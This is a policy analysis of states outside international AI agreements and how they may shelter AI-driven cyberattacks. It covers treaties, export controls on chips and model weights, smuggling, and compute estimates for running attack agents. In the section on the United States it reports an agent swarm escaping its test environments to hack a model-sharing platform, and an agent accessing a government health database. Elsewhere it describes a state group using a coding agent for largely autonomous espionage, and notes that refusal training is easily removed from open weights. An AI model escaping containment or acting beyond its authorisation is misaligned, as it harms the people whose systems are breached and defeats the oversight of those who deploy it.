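# Dealing with states that refuse international AI rules and may shelter AI-driven attacks on the internet

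## Which states stay outside AI rules, and how a state becomes a sanctuary

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between governments on how they will develop, test, sell or use AI systems. Few such agreements exist, and no state has to join them. The states that stay out create a problem for the rest, because attackers can use a computer in one country to attack computers in any other, and they now use AI to do much of the work.

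Suppose a criminal group rents servers in a small state that has signed no AI agreement. The servers provide compute, the chips and machine time needed to run an AI model. The group downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's permission. It then turns the model into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. The agent breaks into hospital and bank computers in a dozen other countries. It may leave behind a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. A worm that uses a language model to choose its actions on each machine is an AI-driven worm. The hijacked machines that the group controls together form a botnet, which the group can use to flood other networks with traffic or hide the source of its next attack.

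The host state is the country from which the attackers run or direct the attack. The victims' police may well trace the attack to the rented servers, but they cannot enter the country, seize the machines or arrest anyone there unless the host state allows it. If that state protects the group, tolerates it or cannot stop it, the group has a sanctuary, a territory where it is safe from arrest and shutdown.

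### The consent rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and apply treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Under Article 35, the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing.

A coalition is a group of states that have accepted common AI rules and act together towards those outside. A non-participating state is any state that has not accepted a given AI agreement, whatever its reason. For example, a coalition of forty states might agree to test powerful models before release, register large data centres and report any agent that escapes its operators' control. A non-participating state would have none of these duties, and the coalition would have no right to send inspectors there.

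Such a state is still bound by customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law. These rules forbid it to use force against other states or to coerce them in their internal affairs. Many governments also hold that a state must not knowingly let attackers use its territory to harm others, though they disagree about how far that duty applies in cyberspace. But these rules deal with harm to other states, and no customary rule requires a government to test a model, count the chips in a data centre or keep the parameters of dangerous models off the internet. The consent rule therefore leaves nearly everything before an attack unregulated, when prevention would be easiest.

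Signing a treaty expresses support for it, but ratification, the formal act of acceptance that often needs a vote in parliament, makes the state a party. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, notes that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed but not yet ratified to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

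### The instruments of late 2026 and who is outside them

The only international treaty devoted to AI that is legally binding in form, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. The list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU, but not China, Russia, India, North Korea, Australia or South Korea.

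Ratification has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified in May 2026, and Portfolio found that no one else had done so by September, so the convention cannot take effect before January 2027.

Even then, the convention would do little about the rented servers. It covers human rights and democratic institutions, excludes national defence, and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties also choose how to deal with companies. In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU and Norway undertake to apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". A conference of the parties will interpret the text and follow its application, but there will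 be no court and no power to impose sanctions. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cited in Portfolio, calls this "expressive hard law", a real treaty that so far works mainly as a signal.

The United Nations (UN) has taken a softer approach that binds no one. In 2025 its General Assembly adopted a resolution setting up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI each year and a global dialogue where governments can discuss how to govern it, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Even so, the United States demanded a recorded vote when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection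 Unit Members* (2026). WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia and China voted in favour, though this did not commit them to any rules because the panel has no powers over them.

Governments also issue declarations at AI summits. These are political statements, and their supporters change from one to the next. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the one issued in Paris in February 2025. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) points out that China refused a non-binding blueprint on responsible military AI. A state's absence from one of these texts is weak evidence of its attitude to AI rules in general and doesn't show how it treats hackers.

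Some of the states outside the rules are also forming their own groups. In June 2026 the US State Department announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as an alternative to global governance, built on partnerships among free-market economies. A month later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A small state may therefore be outside the coalition's rules because it has already accepted another group's terms.

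### The American refusal and the talks with China

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the point to the Security Council the next day. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he supported international dialogue so long as it does not lead to global governance, and told other governments to legislate for their own people as Congress does for Americans. He had said much the same in New Delhi in February, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

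The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024. None of these speeches mentioned withdrawing that signature, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows no renunciation. The United States has therefore signed the only binding AI treaty, though it is also the loudest opponent of new ones. Lawyers could argue over whether the speeches make clear that the United States does not intend to become a party, which would end its Article 18 duty.

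China presents itself as the opposite case. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. But the agreements China and the United States have actually reached are bilateral. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the two would hold a formal dialogue on AI, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified concern about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as common ground. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two leaders established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).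 Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the summit as a whole.

The direct channel between governments could still be the most useful item. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, written for the Brookings Institution, describes a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. The two governments could use the channel to compare what they know before either retaliates against the wrong party.

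The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump came home announcing "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. In the same interview he complained that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used for cyberattacks. Trump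 described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", and under the consent rule they could bind only the United States and China, so Russia and North Korea would have no obligations under them, however good the eventual text.

### Four questions about a state outside the rules

The states outside AI rules range from Australia to North Korea, so a list of them gives a government little to act on. It is more useful to group them by how much AI they can run, why they refuse the rules, whether they control the attackers on their soil, and whom they depend on.

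The size of the danger depends on a state's capability, which includes trained people and compute as well as models. A state with little of its own can sometimes rent or download what it lacks.

Whether a state can be persuaded to accept AI rules depends partly on why it refuses them. Some governments expect to lose a lead if they accept rules. McBride and Thierer make this argument for the United States, saying that rivals would use any binding limit to catch up. They add that inspectors would need deeper access to models and data than any competitor will grant. Other governments distrust their fellow signatories. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a slowdown helps whoever is behind. They cite China's record on trade agreements, along with German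 and Soviet precedents from the last century. This is a reason for suspicion, but no AI treaty has yet bound China, so its compliance with one is untested. Poorer states have a different complaint. In the Assembly's February debate, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. A state may also refuse because it depends on income from conduct that the rules would forbid.

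Whether a state is a sanctuary, and what kind, depends on its control over the attackers. A directing state employs them or gives them orders. A tolerating state knows about them and could stop them, but chooses not to. An unable state would stop them if it had the police, the technicians or control of the territory. Tolerating and unable states can look the same from outside for months, because both leave letters unanswered and the servers keep running. The difference usually becomes clear when foreign investigators hand over names and addresses, or when the government wants a favour and makes arrests.

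A coalition gets its leverage over these states from their dependence on others. Almost every state needs somebody else's chips, cables, banks or fuel, and the supplier may have more influence over it than the coalition does.

| State | AI capability | Reason for staying out | Control over attackers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Modest | Attacks bring in money | Directs them | China, and to a lesser degree Russia |
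| Russia | Middling | Wants controls set nationally | Directs some, tolerates others | Imported chips, trade with China |
| Small state renting out data centres | Large on its soil, little of its own | Income; few officials to spare | Could stop them if told | Chip suppliers, foreign tenants, cables |
| State too weak to police its networks | Very little | Never took up the matter | Unable | Donors, neighbours, foreign network operators |
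| United States | The highest | Fears losing its lead; sovereignty | Strong, except over its own agencies' secret work | Foreign chip factories, allies |

### The questions applied

North Korea is the clearest example of a directing state. Its hackers work for the government. The United States and Britain blamed it for WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A government that finances itself through such theft has no reason to accept rules against it, even though its AI systems are modest. Most of North Korea's trade and much of its internet connection run through China, so China can hurt it in ways that a coalition of distant democracies cannot.

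**Russia** is harder to place. It voted for the UN panel and had a nominee appointed to it, over Ukraine's objections. It could not have taken part in the final drafting of the Council of Europe convention, because the organisation expelled it in 2022. At the Security Council in September 2026, its deputy ambassador said that states should decide on AI controls at the national level, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Kratsios said something close to this at the same meeting, so a test based only on refusing international control would classify Washington and Moscow the same way. They differ in how they treat criminals. Russian military intelligence runs its own attacks, and ransomware gangs have worked from Russian soil for years while sparing Russian victims. In January 2022 the security service FSB arrested members of one such gang, REvil, at American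 request. The authorities could find these people when they wanted to, so toleration describes Russia's conduct better than inability.

**The small state that rents out data centres**, as in the opening example, may have no AI policy and still have a great deal of compute on its territory, in buildings that foreigners own and rent to other foreigners. The US Commerce Department targeted this arrangement on 16 November 2026, when it tightened limits on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for groups that look for the least restrictive AI systems in either the United States or China, and such groups can also look for the data centre owners who ask the fewest questions. Until somebody tells the government what a tenant is doing, the state hardly fits any of the three kinds of sanctuary. It becomes a tolerating state if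 it learns of the attack and leaves the machines on. A phone call to the government has a better chance of working here than in any other case, because the state has the power to act and the rent from one bad customer is seldom worth a dispute with the firm that supplies its chips.

**A state too weak to police its networks** may not object to the coalition's rules. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same Brookings collection, writes that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the capacity to enforce the law against it, and that even small malicious groups could do damage there that spreads across borders. In Myanmar, for example, militias control the areas along the Thai border where large online-fraud compounds operate, so the compounds would stay closed to police even if the central government signed the rules. Pressure on such a government achieves little.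 Qi recommends technical assistance and regional coordination, but these work too slowly to stop an attack already under way.

**The United States** is hard to classify because it has the most capable AI and rejects central control, and attacks have started with its companies' products. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts two incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. No official ordered either intrusion, and American courts and regulators can reach the company, so the country is not a sanctuary for agents of this kind. But American intelligence services also conduct cyber operations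 abroad, and the people who run those operations are as safe at home as their Russian counterparts. A coalition that wants a neutral definition of a directing state will have to accept that it also covers the United States.

### Refusing rules and sheltering attackers are separate facts

A state does not become a sanctuary just by staying outside international AI rules. Australia and South Korea have not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but neither is regarded as a haven for hackers, and their police routinely work with foreign forces. A coalition that treated every non-signatory as a suspect would spend its effort on friendly states.

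Support for AI rules does not make a state safe either. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent for spying. According to Dodge and Hochberg's summary, the agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, against about thirty targets, and roughly four intrusions succeeded. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg take the episode as proof of bad faith, but it more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that an investigator can learn very little about what a government's hackers are doing from its diplomacy on AI.

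The same case shows that an attack can have two host states. The group directed the operation from one state, but the model ran on an American company's service. That service was no sanctuary, because Anthropic was able to close the group's accounts and did so. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines in China, no foreign company could have shut it down.

A signatory can also be a sanctuary against its will. When Ukraine signed the convention in May 2025, it declared that the text would not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regained full control there. Moldova and Georgia have also signed, but neither governs all the land within its recognised borders. Moldova's police cannot operate in Transnistria, and Georgia's cannot operate in Abkhazia or South Ossetia. An attacker could set up servers in Transnistria, on the territory of a state that has signed the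 world's only binding AI treaty, and the Moldovan government would be unable to shut them down.

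## What AI a non-participating state can obtain, and how far supply controls limit it

An attacker with servers in Transnistria would still need an AI model, chips powerful enough to run it and people who can set it up. Instead of buying chips, the attacker could rent cloud computing, where a company supplies the machines and the customer loads the software. Instead of obtaining a model, the attacker could use a hosted AI service such as ChatGPT, where a company runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet. Governments and companies try to block each of these supplies with a different control.

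North Korea is the best test of those controls because few states are under heavier sanctions. Its hackers have still used modern AI. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that South Korean intelligence saw them using generative AI to search for targets in 2024.

### Hosted services and account bans

Using a hosted AI service requires little more than an account and a way to pay. The large American developers do not sell theirs in North Korea, and they close accounts they trace to it. In January 2025, Google reported that North Korean hackers had used its Gemini chatbot to try to learn about the South Korean military and steal cryptocurrency (Asia News Network, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*). OpenAI banned North Korean accounts soon afterwards. In September 2025, Lee reported that a suspected North Korean group had used ChatGPT to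 fake a South Korean military ID (*North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*).

In August 2025, Anthropic found that North Koreans had used its chatbot Claude to invent professional identities, pass coding tests and do the work in remote jobs at large American companies. Claude helped people with limited coding skill or poor English get and keep these jobs, according to Tiền Phong's *Triều Tiên ra mắt chatbot AI nội địa đầu tiên*.

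A ban often fails because the company can judge a customer only by the name, payment method and apparent location they present. Someone who can use a stolen identity to get a job can also use it to open an account. Bans still have some value because the company can read the requests, work out what the attackers were doing, warn their targets and close the account mid-operation.

Monitoring and user bans stop working once an attacker downloads a model's weights (the trained parameters) and runs the model locally. Every request then stays on the attacker's machine, so the developer sees no traffic and has no account to close. The developer also cannot recall the copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that both measures depend on controlling access to the model.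 Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily, and refusals barely hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models.

Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2023, seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians said it had found tools for running and managing AI models locally on infrastructure it linked to the group. NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks* lists them: three common programs for running models on one's own computer, software for searching documents with a model, and frameworks for building agents. Genians noted that this set-up lets operators process stolen documents without sending them to an outside AI company. The firm concluded that Kimsuky was moving beyond writing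 deceptive emails and preparing to use existing models to develop malware and automate attacks. The tools are good evidence of intent and basic competence, but they do not show which models the group ran or how large they were, and the same programs can run a small model on an office computer.

### The Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea showed its first official chatbot at an information technology exhibition in Pyongyang between 19 and 30 October 2026. The AI institute at Kim Il Sung University built the chatbot, called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", with a local company that also sells smartphones, according to *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Tom's Hardware). The chatbot answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. A classifier checks each question before it reaches the model, and a notice on the screen forbids "socio-political"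 or "uncultured" questions.

A banner at the exhibition described the model as "our style", the usual North Korean term for something developed at home. Martyn Williams of 38 North, the Stimson Center's research programme on North Korea, thinks the developers more likely started from a foreign open-weight model. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* lists Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as plausible candidates. Williams also expects that the chatbot runs locally on a closed network. He points out that North Korea has no large data centres, which could hamper its use of the most advanced models.

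This reading is an inference from a television broadcast and some screenshots. The developers did not disclose the model's design or hardware, and a chatbot that looks up answers in approved documents could look much the same. But the inference fits what is known about the country's resources. The Human Rights Foundation in New York described a report that found possible advances in North Korean AI for surveillance, although the country apparently could not acquire advanced chips. Using somebody else's trained model is the obvious way to make progress without such chips.

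### How many months behind a downloaded model is

For a state that can only download models, the lag between open and closed models is a rough measure of how far behind it must stay. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight releases, measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his figures for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, a lag of about three months.

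The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in early November. It has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. For the other main models that Raschka compared, the gap at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag is longer for attacks on computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. High scores on general tests can overstate a model's cyber abilities. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came close to the best Western models on popular tests at its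 July 2026 release, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found its cyber abilities far behind theirs.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what an attacker would experience on an unfamiliar network.

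A government can estimate when an ability will reach an isolated state by adding the lag between closed and open models to the date when a closed model first shows the ability. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch's lag of six to seven months would bring comparable open weights in October or November 2026, while a lag of eight to ten months would bring them between December 2026 and February 2027. Epoch's October result fits the earlier estimate fairly well, since it placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of roughly mid-March to mid-April. That is about when the jump began, and AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will reproduce it.

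Hardware adds a further delay. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article also describes a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, in which the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. By that measure, a state with only gaming computers would get the general ability of an April 2026 model by about April 2027, though Epoch's result does not cover cyber skills.

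So defenders have months to fix the weaknesses that the newest closed models find before anyone can download a model that finds them too, and a coalition can plan around that delay. But the estimate assumes that companies keep publishing their best weights. Nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so whether they do depends heavily on the Chinese government.

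### Controls on model weights

The United States has tried once to control the export of model weights. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. The American law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule excluded open-weight models. It targeted theft and private transfer, and would not have stopped anyone from downloading a published model. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

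In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might impose sanctions or forbid American companies to use Chinese models. It accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training its model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. If the distillation accusation is right, a company can transfer some of a closed hosted model's ability to weights that anyone can download, and an isolated state would benefit without opening an account with the hosted model's provider. A ban on American use would do little to prevent that, because the weights would still be online.

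On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of the 23, six would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The prohibitions would include AI systems that generate malicious code and vary it to avoid detection, if they meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

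The licensing rules reach the general models that an isolated state would actually want. Under the draft, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains it, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October;
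- it has at least two trillion parameters, a size that only four Chinese models had reached, Kimi K3 among them;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or training efficiency.

The exemptions undo much of this. The controls don't cover technology that a developer has already published. New open-source work would qualify for automatic licences, which let an export proceed once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A North Korean operator with a false identity could therefore still try Chinese hosted services.

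The registration duty took effect at once, while the prohibitions and licences were still a proposal in late November. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final list is issued. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online about three weeks after the draft appeared, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Registration is also poorly suited to open publication, because developers must state who will receive the technology and for what purpose, which they cannot know when they post weights for anyone to download.

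Yet the draft may be influencing Chinese companies more than its wording requires. Ding and Anderson found in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all released models with weaker offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Inc. reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has to supply it. If other developers do the same, the lag in cyber abilities could widen while the general lag stays at three months.

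A coalition has little say in how China controls its AI exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's commerce ministry justified the draft curbs partly by the danger of misuse by non-state actors, a concern the coalition shares. But Chinese officials would decide which exports to license, and nothing in the draft would stop them from approving a transfer to Russia.

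### What a given number of chips can do

Training a model and running it place very different demands on chips. Training is a single enormous computation that has to finish before anyone can use the result. Running a model is a stream of small computations, and a state with few chips can simply run fewer copies. A rough formula gives the number:

number of agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second each agent needs

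*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) gives measured figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own service. A server with eight Nvidia H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 1,850 per chip, and each user received at least 20 tokens a second. If an agent writes 20 tokens a second continuously, 16 chips support 16 × 1,850 ÷ 20 = 1,480 agents, and 1,000 chips support 92,500.

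These figures are too high because they count only the chips that were generating text, not those processing users' requests. Across the whole service, DeepSeek used about 1,814 chips on average to generate 168 billion tokens in a day, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. That lowers the results to about 860 agents on 16 chips and 53,500 on 1,000.

An agent also reads far more than a chatbot because it rereads its notes and its tools' output at every step. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek's servers read about 9,200 tokens a second per chip, including text they had already processed and stored. At that rate, if all 100 million tokens were text the model read, 16 chips could process about 127 attempts a day and 1,000 chips about 8,000. Many of those attempts would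 fail, and the damage from the rest would depend on the model and the target.

These numbers are accurate to within about a factor of ten. DeepSeek spread its model over 144 chips to generate text, and a cluster of 16 would be less efficient. DeepSeek's model was also smaller than today's best models. Sixteen H800s have about 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little for Kimi K3. Newer chips have more memory and are faster.

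The same chips would be slow at training a large model. An H800 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and developers usually achieve about 40 per cent of a chip's maximum. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about eight years to complete the 10^26 operations that China's draft uses as a threshold, and 16 would need about 500 years. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch estimates reported by ChinaTalk.

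| Task | 16 H800 chips | 1,000 H800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agents writing continuously, whole-service average | about 860 | about 53,500 |
| Attempts of 100 million tokens a day, reading only | about 127 | about 8,000 |
| Training run of 2 × 10^25 operations | about 100 years | about 19 months |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | about 500 years | about 8 years |

A state with 1,000 chips could train a model of an older generation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 1,000 chips could repeat the final run in about four months if the team already knew what to do. Adapting a downloaded model to a particular task takes far less computing. Chip controls can keep a state like North Korea from building a frontier model, but they would have to keep out almost every advanced chip to stop it from running a model built elsewhere.

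### Chip controls, smuggling and location checks

UN Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in 2017, forbids every state to supply North Korea with industrial machinery and electrical equipment, categories that include computers and chips. American law separately forbids the same exports. For most other states outside the rules, the controls depend on American policy, which changes.

The United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China since October 2022. The AI Diffusion rule would have extended limits to most of the world. Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* explains that a country whose buyers lacked special approval could have imported no more than 50,000 chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule and later drafted one that tied licences to the size of each purchase, but withdrew the draft in March 2026. Fudan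 University notes that purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would reportedly have received the lightest treatment under the draft. An order of that size would be small for a commercial cloud company, but on the figures above, the chips could run tens of thousands of agents.

US policy towards China has both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip well above the earlier limits, in return for a share of the revenue. Later measures tightened access from outside the country. Commerce Department guidance now covers advanced chips that Chinese companies might acquire through overseas subsidiaries, but existing data centres can keep operating, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. Governments can also use chips as a reward for joining an agreement, which gives them a reason to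 keep some supply in reserve.

Smugglers get around the licences with false paperwork and intermediaries. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a firm that was registered as an estate agency but had never sold any property. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

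These smugglers were supplying Chinese buyers, and the cases do not show that advanced chips reached North Korea. However, even a small leak from this trade would be enough. A thousand chips are less than 1 per cent of the middle estimate for a single year, and sixteen fit into two servers, which a van could carry across the Chinese border. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would require monitoring of clusters larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a state could keep a useful cluster below even that strict threshold.

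Location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. If a server in Singapore receives such a reply, the chip cannot be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

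The method costs little and needs no inspectors in the country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a mechanism of this kind in exported chips, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. But a cluster cut off from the internet does not respond. The exporter would then know that the chips were missing but not where they were, and the chips would keep working unless the manufacturer had also built in a way to disable them remotely. A check added to new products also would not cover the chips that smugglers have already moved.

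### Rented computing and customer checks

A state that rents AI chips doesn't have to smuggle them. DeepSeek's 2025 account priced the rental of an H800 chip at $2 an hour. At that rate, 16 chips cost $768 a day and 1,000 cost about $17.5 million a year, so the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would pay for the larger cluster for about 85 years. The difficulty for North Korea is finding a company that will accept it as a customer.

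A cloud company can check a customer's identity and payments and see how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Unlike the operator of a hosted service, it usually cannot see what the software is doing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. Such a rule covers only the providers that one government can regulate. A customer can get around it by renting through a reseller or a front company, or by using a data centre in a state that requires no checks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, legally rented advanced American chips in South-East Asia and the Middle East because the export rules covered shipments of chips and not remote use. A reporting duty aimed at large training runs would also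 miss most attackers, who only need to run a finished model on a modest number of chips.

Many cloud companies also host open-weight models, so customers don't have to set anything up. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. A provider can ban an attacker's account, as OpenAI can, but the attacker can then use the same model through another provider. With a closed model, a ban cuts off access to the model itself, at least until the attacker opens a new account.

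The owner of a rented machine can switch it off within minutes of learning who the tenant is, whereas a coalition cannot reach a server smuggled into Pyongyang. Tight chip controls may therefore help the coalition even when they only push attackers from owning machines to renting them.

### Skilled people

North Korea has trained programmers for decades. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's work on machine learning to the 1990s, when researchers applied it to air pollution and drought, and finds later work on COVID-19 symptoms. NK Insider reports that North Korean students have taken the top four places in an international programming contest. The state also has many remote workers, employed abroad under false names, who use Western software and AI tools every day.

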